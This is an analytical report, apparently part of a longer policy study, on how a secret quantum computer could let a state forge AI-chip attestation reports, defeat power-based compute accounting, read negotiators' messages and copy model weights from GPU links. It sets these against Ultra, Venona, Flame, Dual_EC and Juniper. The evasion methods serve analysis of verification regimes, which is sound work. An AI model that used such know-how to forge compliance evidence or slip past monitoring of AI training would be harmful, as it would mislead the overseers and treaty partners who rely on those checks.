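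Some evidence suggests that governments can get this sort of cooperation from companies. Marin Ivezic, a quantum security consultant, gives two examples in *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (2026). IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Outside researchers did not rediscover it until the late 1980s. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to shut off its two most capable models, and the order took effect within hours.

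Neither company had to sign anything false, though, which would be a much bigger demand. Exposure could ruin a chip maker's foreign sales, so it would have a strong motive to resist. The employees who control the signing equipment would also know what they had done. With a CRQC, a government could forge the signature without involving the company.

A state that compels a chip maker to help may also get less than it would from a CRQC. If NVIDIA keeps no copies of its chips' private identity keys, it could be ordered to certify invented keys but could not hand over real ones, and a verifier with a list of the chips' real public keys would notice the invented ones. AMD's position appears to be different. Its customers can request certificates for firmware versions that AMD has not yet released, and each version gives the chip a different key. To issue such a certificate, AMD must calculate the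 public half of a key that the chip has never used. It probably does this from secrets it has kept, in which case a legal order could force it to hand over the chips' real keys.

Foreign states also have cheaper methods. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. A state that can exploit such flaws may not need a CRQC to forge reports. But manufacturers can repair many flaws and revoke a stolen key, whereas a CRQC could break a replacement key of the same type just as easily.

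The asymmetry therefore seems real but moderate, and it applies only to forgery. Chip makers do not have the session keys that protect other governments' messages, so ordering NVIDIA to cooperate would not help the US read them. The US would gain as much as anyone else from using the machine to read messages.

### What a forged signature cannot change

Suppose B gives A the hash of its training log every night. In July, A asks to see the log for 10 January. B can sign whatever it likes, but it cannot produce a different log with the hash that A has held since January. Babbush and colleagues relied on the same property when they published the hash of their secret circuit, which committed them to that circuit without disclosing it. The hash protects the log only from later changes, so A cannot use it to detect a log that was already false when B wrote it in January.

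Forging a report also doesn't change what the chips physically do. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full load use around 7 megawatts before cooling. If B's reports show these chips as idle, a power meter will still register the load. Baker and colleagues want to use such measurements for "compute accounting", in which the verifier checks that declared work makes up nearly all the computing that took place. Undeclared work might make the declared jobs seem too slow, push power use above what those jobs needed, or produce a detailed pattern of power use that doesn't match them.

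This method works best against a lie about how much computing B did. If B declares a permitted training run and carries out a forbidden one of the same size, total power use may look normal. A would need to examine finer patterns in the power use, and Baker and colleagues list modelling these patterns among the unsolved problems. Satellite images have a similar limit, since they can show a new building or a larger cooling plant but not which model is being trained. Meter readings can also be forged on their way to A if they are signed with a breakable signature scheme.

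A genuine report from the same chip could also expose a forgery, though this risk is smaller when the forger owns the chip. B can keep its chips from answering A, so a genuine report could contradict B's forgeries only if B made a mistake, such as selling a chip or letting inspectors query one directly. A and C don't control B's chips. If either of them forged a report showing forbidden firmware on a chip, B could have that chip answer a new challenge in front of witnesses a few hours later. That would establish the chip's current state, but B would need records lodged earlier to show that the chip hadn't run forbidden firmware before then.

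Two contradictory reports with valid signatures would also suggest that someone other than the chip had the key, but not who it was.

### Old records and uncertain dates

The date in a signed record is only what the signer chose to write. AMD, for instance, dates each chip certificate one day before issuing it, so that customers whose clocks differ from AMD's do not reject it. Someone who computes a key in 2027 can use it to sign a report dated 2024, and nothing in the signature will show when it was made. Ivezic calls this "Trust Now, Forge Later". If everyone knew when the first CRQC started work, they could still trust any signed record they could prove they had received before then. If the machine is secret, only its holder knows that date, so nobody else can apply this test. A can still be sure that nobody has altered the copies in its own archive, but not that they were true when they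 arrived. Records that surface later from someone else's archive are much weaker evidence. Linking records by their hashes, as *AMORT-V1* does, makes it hard to insert a backdated report, provided that A already has the later links.

### What the holder could read

For reading, no single key plays the role of the root key, because each session has its own secrets. At ten minutes per session, the holder could decrypt 144 sessions a day, out of perhaps millions recorded. It would have to choose which ones to decrypt based on who was talking to whom, and when.

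Negotiators' messages would be among B's first targets. Babbush and colleagues list web traffic and end-to-end encrypted messaging among the systems that rely on elliptic curves. If B could read the messages between A's delegation and its capital, it could learn which inspections A would give up and which sites A already suspected. Some messaging systems change their keys with almost every reply, so reading a long conversation could take dozens of runs of the quantum computer. But an official's connection to a ministry server might stay open all day on one key exchange, so reading it might take only one run.

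The holder of an early machine might be able to read diplomats' messages before it could forge chip reports. Many internet connections use 256-bit elliptic curves for key exchange. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking one would take about 1,200 logical qubits. Their circuits grow in proportion to the key length, so breaking a 384-bit chip key would take roughly 1,700 to 1,800.

Reading monitoring data takes little quantum computation if the data travels in bulk. Thousands of chip reports may pass through one encrypted connection, and a single run would decrypt them all. If a verifier or an outside state had the quantum computer, the reports might show it how many chips a data centre had and when they were busy. A prover would already know what its own chips were doing and would be more interested in the verifier's internal discussions. From those, it could learn which of its false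 reports the verifier had doubted, and make the next ones more convincing. That would make forgery safer, though the prover might reveal that it was reading the discussions if it fixed a discrepancy the verifier had mentioned only in private.

Trade secrets are exposed wherever the holder of a CRQC can record the encrypted link that carries them. One such link is the connection between a GPU and its host processor, which passes through memory that the data centre's operator can see. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the two sides derive every session key from one shared master secret, and listed 44 of these keys for an H100. An operator with access to a CRQC could record the opening key exchange and the traffic, then recover all 44 keys with one run. The traffic may include a model's weights, so a government that hosts a foreign AI company's servers could copy the company's models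 while every attestation report was genuine and showed no problem with the chips.

The holder could not read everything. Post-quantum key exchange already protects some internet traffic, and embassies can encrypt their messages with strong symmetric keys delivered by courier.

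## Ultra and Venona in the declassified record

Governments have secretly read one another's encrypted messages before, and two cases now have a large public record. Ultra was the British name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers in the Second World War, above all from Enigma, the German armed forces' cipher machine. Venona was the American codename for a long effort to read telegrams that Soviet spies had sent in the 1940s. Britain kept Ultra secret for about 30 years, and the United States kept Venona secret for about 50. The holder of a secret CRQC would be in the same position as both governments, able to read others' messages but unable to admit it.

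### What Britain could read

When an Enigma operator typed a letter of a message, current ran through a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, and then through three rotors, which each scrambled the alphabet differently. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors by another path to light a lamp showing the enciphered letter. At least one rotor turned with every keystroke, so the same letter came out differently each time. The receiver needed a machine with the same settings, which most German networks changed daily.

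Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of Enigma's rotors in 1932 and gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, read the German air force's main key almost every day from May 1940. The German navy used Enigma more carefully. Bletchley read its home-waters traffic from the summer of 1941, with help from captured key lists. On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could no longer read their messages until December.

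Late in the war, Bletchley could still read only part of the German traffic. The historian Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence*, reports that in March 1944 Bletchley worked on more than 100,000 messages, not counting the navy's, and solved the keys for just over half. The figure was 62% for the air force and 30% for the army. Sometimes Bletchley solved a message almost at once, but stricter German operators or changes to the machine often delayed it.

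The German navy's addition of a fourth rotor to its Enigma machines shut Bletchley out for ten months, but a change that small would not stop a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). The target would have to switch to a different encryption algorithm.

### Rationing and cover sources

Bletchley sent Ultra to commanders abroad through special liaison units, small teams that deciphered each report at a headquarters, showed it to the few officers on an approved list and then destroyed it. People who knew the secret were supposed to stay away from places where the enemy might capture them. In March 1944 George Marshall, the head of the US Army, sent General Eisenhower similar rules for American commanders. They were not to risk the source for a passing tactical gain, or to attack a target Ultra had revealed until air reconnaissance or some other cover had provided a separate explanation.

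Allied governments also kept decrypts from their own agencies. According to *Venona*, a documentary history from the NSA and the CIA (Benson and Warner, 1996), the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime forerunner, received certain Ultra reports only through a branch it had created to deal with the British. Neither the OSS nor the FBI saw the US Army's decrypts of foreign diplomatic messages.

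A cover source is a second, plausible source of the same information, arranged so that acting on a decrypt does not reveal the code-breaking. The best-known examples are flights over the Mediterranean in 1941 and 1942. The German and Italian armies in North Africa depended on supply ships from Italy, and British code-breakers often knew when a convoy would sail and by what route. Before attacking, the British would send an aircraft to where it and the convoy were likely to see each other. The crew did not know why they had been sent there, so they could not reveal the secret if captured. When the attack came, the Italians and Germans could attribute it to the aircraft's sighting, which was real.

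According to an often-repeated story, the British once attacked a convoy from Naples without time to arrange a reconnaissance flight as cover. They then supposedly radioed congratulations to an imaginary agent in Naples, in a cipher they expected the Germans to read. The story may have been embellished.

A cover source works only for facts that A could have learned some other way. Suppose A reads B's messages and learns that B has built a secret data centre. A can photograph the site by satellite, claim to have found it that way, and complain openly. But if A learns that B's declared chips are running forbidden firmware, it cannot plausibly claim to have learned this by satellite. A might have to invent an informant, or ask for an inspection and hope that B does not wonder why A chose that building at that time.

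### The Coventry legend

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers destroyed much of central Coventry and killed more than 500 people. According to legend, Churchill knew from Enigma that the city was the target and let it burn to protect the secret. The story comes largely from F. W. Winterbotham, who ran the liaison units and whose 1974 book *The Ultra Secret* made Ultra widely known. The notes to GlobalSpec's *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* recommend the book as an overview but warn of errors, because Winterbotham relied almost entirely on his memory.

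The wartime records don't support him. In the days before the raid, decrypts showed that the German air force was planning a very large operation called Moonlight Sonata. They didn't name Coventry in a form that anyone at Bletchley understood, and intelligence staff thought London was the most likely target. On the afternoon of the 14th, British radio monitors found, without help from that day's decrypts, that the bombers' navigation beams crossed over Coventry. The RAF then tried its planned countermeasures, including jamming the beams and bombing German airfields, but they did little good. Churchill had set out for the country that afternoon but turned back to London because he expected the raid there.

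The convoy flights are better evidence than Coventry of how Britain behaved. Britain used the intelligence constantly and took care to provide another explanation for what it knew. Coventry is not evidence that a government will sacrifice a city to protect its code-breaking, though people often cite it as proof.

### Why German inquiries cleared Enigma

The secret lasted partly because of rationing, and partly because the Germans explained away several good clues. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an article in an NSA journal, describes how in 1939 they found evidence, including decrypts, that a Polish organisation had been reading Enigma. Captured papers and interrogations did not reveal how. The Germans made some changes to their procedures and dropped the matter. In 1943 they found more evidence of the Polish success, at a time when there were strong signs that the Allies were reading the German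 navy's Enigma. That August an agent inside the US Navy warned that the Americans were reading it. U-boat command logged the warning, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), but little followed. Germany's wartime code makers did not accept that Enigma had been broken until the British disclosure of 1974.

The Germans investigated repeatedly, and Ratcliff notes that every internal inquiry certified the ciphers as secure. Ratcliff's *Search for Security*, a separate study of the navy's investigations, concludes that the investigators used flawed methods and would not seriously consider fairly obvious signs that the ciphers had been broken. They blamed Allied agents and, most of all, Allied superiority in radar and other ways of locating ships. These explanations were attractive partly because they had some basis. The Allies did have better radar and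 were locating U-boats by taking bearings on their radio transmissions, and an inquiry that finds one real cause can easily stop looking for others.

Another reason the Germans believed Enigma was secure was the number of possible settings (Ratcliff 2003, *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*). A standard army machine came with five rotors, of which the operator used three, so there were 60 ways to choose and order them. The three rotors had 26³ = 17,576 starting positions. The plugboard swapped ten pairs of letters, and there were about 151 trillion ways to choose the pairs. Multiplying these gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. Trying them all at a million a second would take about five million years.

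Bletchley's staff avoided trying all 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings by starting with a crib, a guess at part of the message, such as the standard opening of a weather report. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so they could slide the crib along the intercepted text and reject any position where a letter in the crib matched the intercepted letter beneath it. With a 20-letter crib, this rejected more than half of the wrong positions. An electromechanical machine called the bombe then ran through the 60 × 17,576, or about a million, combinations of rotor order and position. For each one, it worked out which plugboard connections the crib would require. A wrong rotor setting usually led to a contradiction, such as one letter being joined to two others. The plugboard therefore did fairly little to slow the attack, although it accounted for most of the 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings.

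A state makes a similar mistake if it judges an RSA key safe by the years an ordinary computer would need to factor it, when the attacker has a quantum computer. The difference is that Shor's method is public, so investigators in a relying state could not call the attack impossible, though they could still say that nobody has a quantum computer able to run it. After a suspicious run of bad luck, they would probably look first for a spy, a stolen key or a software flaw, and they would often find one because these are common.

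### German reading of Allied convoy ciphers

While Britain was reading Enigma, the German navy's radio intelligence service, the B-Dienst, was reading British naval ciphers. Its greatest success was against Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British, Americans and Canadians shared for Atlantic convoys. From early 1942 the B-Dienst could at times read most of the messages it intercepted in this cipher, though often too late to be useful. When it read them in time, U-boat command could move its boats into a convoy's path.

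The British discovered this mainly by reading the U-boats' orders, some of which reflected information that the Germans could hardly have had without reading Allied convoy signals. By the spring of 1943 the evidence was convincing, and in June the Allies replaced the cipher. The discovery took so long partly because Bletchley could not read the U-boats' Enigma from February to December 1942, which covered much of the B-Dienst's best period.

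So each side was reading the other's messages in early 1943, and Britain found its own leak because it could see what the enemy knew. A relying state without access to the holder's communications would lack that check. The holder could also be exposed. Even if it protected its official links with post-quantum cryptography, an ordinary spy could tell its rival what it had been reading.

### How Arlington Hall read one-time pads

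Venona began on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, the US Army's code-breaking centre in Virginia and a forerunner of the NSA. The army had been collecting Soviet diplomatic telegrams since 1939 without studying them. According to Benson and Warner, the officer who ordered the work was particularly worried that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler. At first, nobody at Arlington Hall knew that many of the telegrams came from spies working for the KGB (as it was later called) or for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence.

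Soviet clerks first replaced the words and phrases of each telegram with four-digit groups from a codebook. They then added random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and the receiver had. If the digits are truly random and never reused, the result is unbreakable, because it could stand for any message of that length. But in early 1942, for unknown reasons, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages. It bound the duplicates into separate booklets, often with different page numbers, and sent them to different users.

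If two messages use the same pad page, an eavesdropper can cancel the random digits. Suppose one clerk sends the code group 3175 and another sends 2290, and both add the pad digits 8462. They add digit by digit without carrying, so the telegrams contain 1537 and 0652. Subtracting the second from the first without borrowing gives 1985, the same as 3175 minus 2290, because the pad digits cancel. An analyst who guesses that the second group is 2290, a common one, can add it to 1985 and get 3175. If that is also a common group, the guess was probably right, and the analyst can test it further on the groups that follow.

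Lieutenant Richard Hallock found the first duplicated pages in trade telegrams in the autumn of 1943. Some specialists thought that using a page only twice gave too little to work with. In November 1944 Cecil Phillips and his colleagues found that KGB telegrams shared pages with the trade ones. Arlington Hall still didn't have the codebook. The linguist Meredith Gardner reconstructed it by working out what its code groups meant from how they were used. On 20 December 1946 he read a list of atomic bomb scientists in a telegram from December 1944.

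Venona's yield was modest. NSA's *Venona Story* puts the number of translations at about 3,000, many partial. Arlington Hall and its successors could read 49% of the telegrams that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. They never read a telegram soon enough to act on it as events unfolded. The work continued until October 1980, more than 30 years after the last of the duplicated pages went into use.

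The holder of a CRQC would learn far more from old recordings than Gardner did, getting complete texts in most cases without his years of guesswork.

### How Moscow found out

The Soviet Union learned of Venona early. In the spring of 1944 Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. The tip was probably too vague to be useful. Benson and Warner suggest that it worried senior officials more than the cryptographers, since the only change visible in the telegrams was a cosmetic one on 1 May. That change left the pad's page numbers unenciphered, which made duplicate pages easier to find.

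William Weisband had handled a source in the Californian aircraft industry for the KGB before he went into army code-breaking during the war, and he joined Arlington Hall's Russian section around the start of 1945. An internal history by NSA (1995), later released with many deletions, describes him as a sociable man who wandered about and asked a secretary to show him anything interesting. He stood behind Gardner and watched him read the list of scientists. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, regularly received translations after he arrived in Washington as liaison officer in the autumn of 1949, while the CIA received none until 1953.

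By the time Weisband could have told Moscow that Arlington Hall was reading KGB messages, the Americans already had almost all the telegrams encrypted with duplicated one-time pad pages, so Moscow could not undo the damage. A relying state that switched to post-quantum cryptography would likewise be unable to protect old traffic that had already been intercepted.

The Soviets also had to limit how they used what they knew. If every suspect had vanished as soon as Gardner identified a cover name, the Americans would have looked for a leak. By late September 1949, Philby had learned that investigators believed the agent CHARLES was the physicist Klaus Fuchs. In October, Moscow began warning agents in America who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee, and some did. Fuchs stayed in Britain and confessed in January 1950.

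Arlington Hall also had difficulty telling a leak from bad luck. During 1948, several other Soviet cipher systems that it had been reading, or was about to read, went out of use. In August, the Soviets ordered that enciphered messages be sent by land line as much as possible, which put them out of reach of radio interception. The US Navy studied the matter that October, found no clear evidence of a leak, and thought the changes could be reasonable security measures. According to NSA's internal history, which was written with knowledge of Weisband, there is little doubt that he played a part, but no single change can be attributed to him with certainty.

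The holder of a CRQC could face the same puzzle. If its target suddenly moved to post-quantum cryptography, someone might have betrayed the secret, or the target might equally be following published advice. This uncertainty also helps the target, which can repair its systems without showing that it suspects anything.

### Why the decrypts stayed out of court

In December 1948 the FBI identified the Soviet agent SIMA as Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department. It could not use the telegrams to charge her, so it routed bait documents through her office. In March 1949 it arrested her while she was with a Soviet official and had the papers in her purse. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, or possibly someone above him, forbade agents to mention the decrypts at her trial. Robert Lamphere, the agent who worked with Gardner, testified that the first suspicion had come from a reliable "confidential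 informant" that was not a wiretap.

Juries convicted Coplon at two trials, but appeal courts overturned both verdicts. The appeals mostly concerned her arrest without a warrant and the FBI's wiretaps, so the decrypts might not have saved the convictions. Other suspects never came to trial. Theodore Hall, a young physicist who had passed on secrets from the atomic bomb project, faced questioning in 1951 but no charges, probably because prosecutors had no case without Venona.

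The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* quotes an internal memo of February 1956 in which Alan Belmont, then the FBI's third-ranking official, gave reasons for keeping the telegrams out of court. He wanted to hide how far the code-breaking had progressed, but he was more concerned that the telegrams were weak evidence. A judge might exclude them as hearsay. They were full of gaps, and almost anything in a translation "may in the future be radically revised". The KGB also used cover names, changed them often and sometimes gave the same one to two people.

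His example was ANTENNA. One telegram seemed to describe ANTENNA as a 25-year-old Communist Party member who had taken a course at Cooper Union in New York and worked for the Army Signal Corps. Another gave his wife's name as Ethel. The FBI found a man who matched nearly all of this, Joseph Weichbrod, whose wife was also called Ethel, but ANTENNA was Julius Rosenberg. Later work showed that the first telegram described an engineer whom Rosenberg had suggested as a recruit.

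The telegrams were even more ambiguous about Ethel Rosenberg. Gardner's 1947 version of one telegram mentioned ANTENNA's wife and, after a gap, her "husband's work". The missing words would have shown how she was connected to that work. The final translation fills the gap with a statement that she knew about it, which doesn't establish that she took part.

The government tried the Rosenbergs in March 1951, largely on the testimony of Ethel's brother David Greenglass and his wife, and executed them in June 1953. The jury and the public saw none of the telegrams. For more than 40 years many people believed that the couple were innocent, or that the government had framed them. Benson and Warner concede that the secrecy did political and social harm. Some Americans suspected the government of protecting known spies, and others suspected it of inventing them. Benson and Warner still consider the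 secrecy defensible, because in the middle of the Korean War officials were unwilling to give up any advantage in code-breaking, even one that Moscow knew about.

President Truman may not have known about Venona. Benson and Warner found no definite evidence that anyone had told him, and he went on dismissing the spy charges as a Republican invention. A secret of this kind can therefore distort policy in the state that holds it, because the officials who know that a rival is cheating on an agreement may not be the ones who decide how to respond.

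### The argument after publication

The CIA and the NSA released the first 49 telegrams on 11 July 1995, according to the CIA's *Press Release on VENONA Documents* (1995), and nearly all the rest within about a year. The release changed some minds, including those of Walter and Miriam Schneir, who wrote the article in The Nation. They had argued in a 1960s book that the Rosenbergs were framed, but now accepted that the telegrams were authentic and had led investigators to Julius Rosenberg, among others.

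The Schneirs still objected to treating the telegrams as independent proof. Analysts had used names and events from the FBI's files to fill gaps and identify cover names, and some of those names had come from Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet courier who went to the FBI in 1945. The close agreement that historians had noted between the telegrams and her testimony may therefore be partly circular. It is hard to judge how much, because the NSA has not published how each telegram was solved.

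The case of Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, was harder to settle. A telegram from March 1945 describes an agent called ALES. Lamphere wrote in 1950 that ALES might be Hiss, and by 1995 NSA's internal history presented this as beyond doubt, although it opens with a warning that a name in the telegrams is not certain proof of spying. Lowenthal's *Venona and Alger Hiss* (2000) disputed the identification. The American Scholar's *The Mystery of Ales* criticises two historians for printing Hiss's name in brackets where the Soviet documents have only "Ales".

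The identification of Weisband's own cover name became firmer in a similar way. A June 1943 telegram mentions an agent called ZVENO, who had just taken a four-week Italian course in a place in Virginia whose name ends in "-ington" and was about to leave for Britain. These details fit Weisband's army record closely. The 1995 internal history calls the match only "possible", while *Venona Story* presents it as fact.

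Decrypts from a CRQC would be better evidence in some ways, because they would rarely have gaps and nobody would need to reconstruct a codebook. But an official's message that "the second site is running again" would still need interpreting, and the sender could still be wrong. The accuser would also have to persuade other states that it had not made the message up. The best proof would be to show that it could break the cipher, but that would destroy the source and remind everyone that a state able to do that could also forge signatures.

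The FBI's approach to Coplon is probably the best model for using decrypts in a dispute about compliance. A state that learns of a violation from decrypts can look for other evidence that it can disclose, for example by requesting an inspection at the right place. If the agreement allows no such inspection, or the violation leaves no trace that inspectors could find, the state cannot prove the violation.

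### Forgery and the missing cases

Neither case provides much evidence about forging. Anyone who had the day's Enigma settings could have enciphered a false order that a German operator would have deciphered in the normal way. Bletchley had thousands of daily keys, yet false Enigma messages play almost no part in the published accounts. One likely reason is the risk of discovery, since a U-boat might reply to a false order and its headquarters would know that it had sent no such order. This suggests that a state able to both read and forge messages may prefer to read them, but it is weak evidence, because Britain was not trying to pass an inspection. Cases of forged certificates bear on the question more directly.

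The public record is also a biased sample of code-breaking. Historians can compare what Bletchley read with what the Germans suspected because the Allies won the war, captured German papers and questioned German code-breakers. Few other cases allow this comparison. Even in this case, governments have released files slowly. *German Cryptanalytic Attacks on the British World War II "TYPEX" Machine* (2018) discusses an Allied report, secret until that year, on German attempts to break Britain's high-grade cipher machine. According to Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, an independent researcher's study, British and American agencies still withhold the methods behind Venona.

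Cases missing from the declassified record could bias its lessons in either direction. A state that broke a cipher, used the results carelessly and lost access within weeks may have left little to declassify, so secret code-breaking may look easier to sustain than it is. But the longest-lasting successes may also still be secret, perhaps because they are still running, which would make it look harder to sustain.

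## Flame, Dual_EC and Crypto AG as cases of hidden cryptographic advantage

Flame, spyware found in 2012, is the closest known precedent for secretly forging digital signatures. Its makers used an unpublished method to create a certificate that Windows accepted as Microsoft's. The other two cases involve trust in a standard or a supplier. Dual_EC, an American standard for generating random numbers, used constants that could hide a trapdoor. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines.

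### How a hash collision moves a signature

A digital signature covers a document's hash. If two documents have the same hash, which is called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. A forger who creates such a pair can get someone to sign the harmless document and then attach the signature to the harmful one, without learning the signer's private key.

MD5, a hash function from 1991, produces 128-bit hashes. Finding a document that matches a given hash should take about 2¹²⁸ tries, but finding a collision, meaning any two documents with the same hash, should take only about 2⁶⁴, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of documents. In 2004 cryptographers published a much faster way to find MD5 collisions, but the two documents in each pair could differ only in a short, random-looking stretch.

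A later method, the chosen-prefix collision, lets the forger begin with two different meaningful texts. MD5 reads a document in blocks of 512 bits and updates a 128-bit running value after each one. The two texts produce different running values, so the forger tries short pieces of filler until the difference between the values has a form the forger knows how to remove. The forger then adds specially built pairs of blocks that each remove part of the difference, until the running values are equal. If the rest of the two documents is identical, so are their hashes. In 2009 Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, and several colleagues presented a false certificate authority they had made this way.

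### How Flame passed as a Windows update

Microsoft had been moving its new signatures away from MD5 since at least 2008, but it overlooked a service that issued licensing certificates to customers. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one an ordinary licensing certificate and the other able to sign software. They got Microsoft's service to sign the ordinary one, then copied that signature to the other.

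The service itself filled in details such as the serial number, so Flame's makers had to predict these before computing the collision, and they probably failed many times. Sotirov (2012), in *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, thought the job was likely 10 to 100 times harder than the 2009 forgery.

An infected computer then posed as the route to Windows Update for other machines on its local network and sent them Flame as a signed update. The signature passed Windows' check, so Windows installed Flame. On Windows Vista and earlier versions, any certificate from the licensing service could sign software, so Flame's makers needed the collision only for newer versions.

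Iran's computer emergency team and the security laboratories Kaspersky Lab and CrySyS Lab discovered Flame in May 2012. Most of the infected machines were in Iran. According to Kaspersky, Flame had been active since at least 2010, and CrySyS found a file suggesting that an early version existed in 2007, so the spyware had probably been active for two to five years. The forged signature may be more recent. Flame's operators chose their targets carefully, which may be why it took so long to find.

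Microsoft responded quickly once it knew. On 3 June it announced that attackers had exploited an "older cryptography algorithm" to sign code as Microsoft, and it made Windows stop trusting the certificates involved. It could do this because it controlled both the signing service and the software that checked the signatures, and because it already used better hash functions. A relying state whose chips can sign only with elliptic curves would not be able to fix such a problem as easily.

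Collisions would also undermine the hash commitments that a verification regime might use. If A accepted MD5 hashes, B could write two training logs with the same hash, deposit the hash in January and decide in July which log to show. Finding a SHA-384 collision by brute force would take about 2¹⁹² tries on an ordinary computer, and nobody has published a practical shortcut.

### What one certificate revealed

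Investigators had the forged certificate but never found the ordinary one that Microsoft had signed. Stevens had developed a technique for detecting a collision attack from only one of the two documents. It tests possible differences between the filler in that document and in its missing partner, and checks whether the two running values would have become equal. This is so unlikely to happen by chance that a match is good evidence of a collision attack. Stevens found a match, but the pattern of differences did not fit any published attack. In a June 2012 statement from CWI, the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science, he said the new variant had "required world-class cryptanalysis".

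In 2015, Fillinger and Stevens published a fuller and more restrained analysis, *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, which reconstructed much of the makers' method from the certificate's four collision blocks. The first two blocks removed one part of the difference and let other parts change almost at random, and the last two removed what was left.

The most likely version of the attack required about 2⁴⁹·³ MD5 steps, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. About 560 cores could do this in three days, which even a university group could manage. The published attack needed only about 2⁴⁴·⁵⁵ steps, roughly one twenty-seventh as many. Fillinger and Stevens concluded that the makers had real expertise but showed no sign of techniques better than those in the open literature.

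Flame is evidence that a state can develop its own attack in secret, but not that the state was years ahead of academic research. Free software for chosen-prefix collisions had been available since mid-2009, so Flame's makers either built their own version before then or had some reason to prefer it. They may have had better methods that they did not use, although Fillinger and Stevens saw little reason for them to hold any back, since nobody had yet published a way to detect such attacks from a single certificate.

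Some details will probably never be settled. In *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware*, Fillinger (2013) proposed a new explanation for how the malware's makers had used one speed-up technique, but could not test it conclusively with only one sample.

The evidence about who made Flame is weaker than the evidence about how it worked, and nothing in the mathematics identifies the makers. Both laboratories were nearly certain that a state was responsible. The Washington Post reported in June 2012 that Flame was a joint American and Israeli project, but its sources were unnamed officials and experts.

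An attack using a CRQC would leave less evidence for investigators than Flame did. Flame's certificate contained blocks that only a collision attack would explain. A signature made with a private key computed from the public key would contain no such blocks, and the attacker would not need to trick a signing service first.

### How Dual_EC could hide a trapdoor

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable. Most devices produce them with a generator, a program that expands a small secret number, called its state, into a long stream of random-looking output. Anyone who learns the state can predict the later output and the keys made from it.

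Dual_EC was one such generator. The NSA designed it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as a standard in 2006. It uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. From its current state *s*, it takes the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* as output and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as its next state.

Someone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can work out the point *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*. The result, *dsQ* = *sP*, gives the next state and everything after it. The generator drops two of the coordinate's 32 bytes, but this leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Whoever chooses the points can easily choose *d* at the same time. To find *d*, anyone else would have to solve a discrete logarithm, which is infeasible without a quantum computer or an unpublished method.

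Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had built a weakness into a 2006 standard. The article did not name Dual_EC, but its description fits, and NIST withdrew its recommendation of the algorithm. The case against the NSA is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published the number *d* for the standard's own points, which would be direct proof.

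### How Juniper's trapdoor changed hands

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual_EC in 2008 to ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen devices. Organisations, including parts of the US government, used these devices to encrypt traffic between sites. Juniper chose its own *Q* and later said that a second generator processed the output before anyone could see it. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) examined dozens of versions of the software and found that, because of a programming error, the second generator never ran.

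Each device openly sends a random number at the start of a connection, and the same 2008 release lengthened that number from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes of one output to recover the state, so the old length would have prevented the attack. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. Juniper has not explained how it generated its *Q*, and nobody outside the company knows whether anyone had the matching *d*.

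In 2012 an intruder changed Juniper's source code, replacing only *Q* and the expected answer for a self-test that would otherwise have failed. If the intruder knew the *d* for the new *Q*, as seems very likely, they could read traffic from devices running the new software, which anyone relying on the old *d* could no longer read.

Juniper shipped the intruder's constant for more than three years. In December 2015 it announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. Within days outside researchers traced the problem to Dual_EC, as one of them, Matthew Green, explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015). Checkoway and colleagues then bought a device, installed a point of their own and decrypted its connections from recorded traffic. They also found that the altered software's output was indistinguishable from that of earlier versions, so testing the random numbers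 could not have exposed the change. Juniper first repaired the software by restoring its original *Q*, which would have returned access to anyone who had the original *d*.

The firmware shows that a hidden advantage can pass to someone else without its first owner or its victims noticing, though it does not identify the intruder.

The holder of a CRQC would face a related risk. The private keys it computes would be much easier to steal than the machine itself, since a 384-bit root key fits in 48 bytes. A spy who copied that key could let another state forge reports from every chip under that root. The holder could still forge reports itself, so it might never notice the theft. The ability to read messages would be harder to steal, because each session needs another run of the machine.

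### What Crypto AG's owners read

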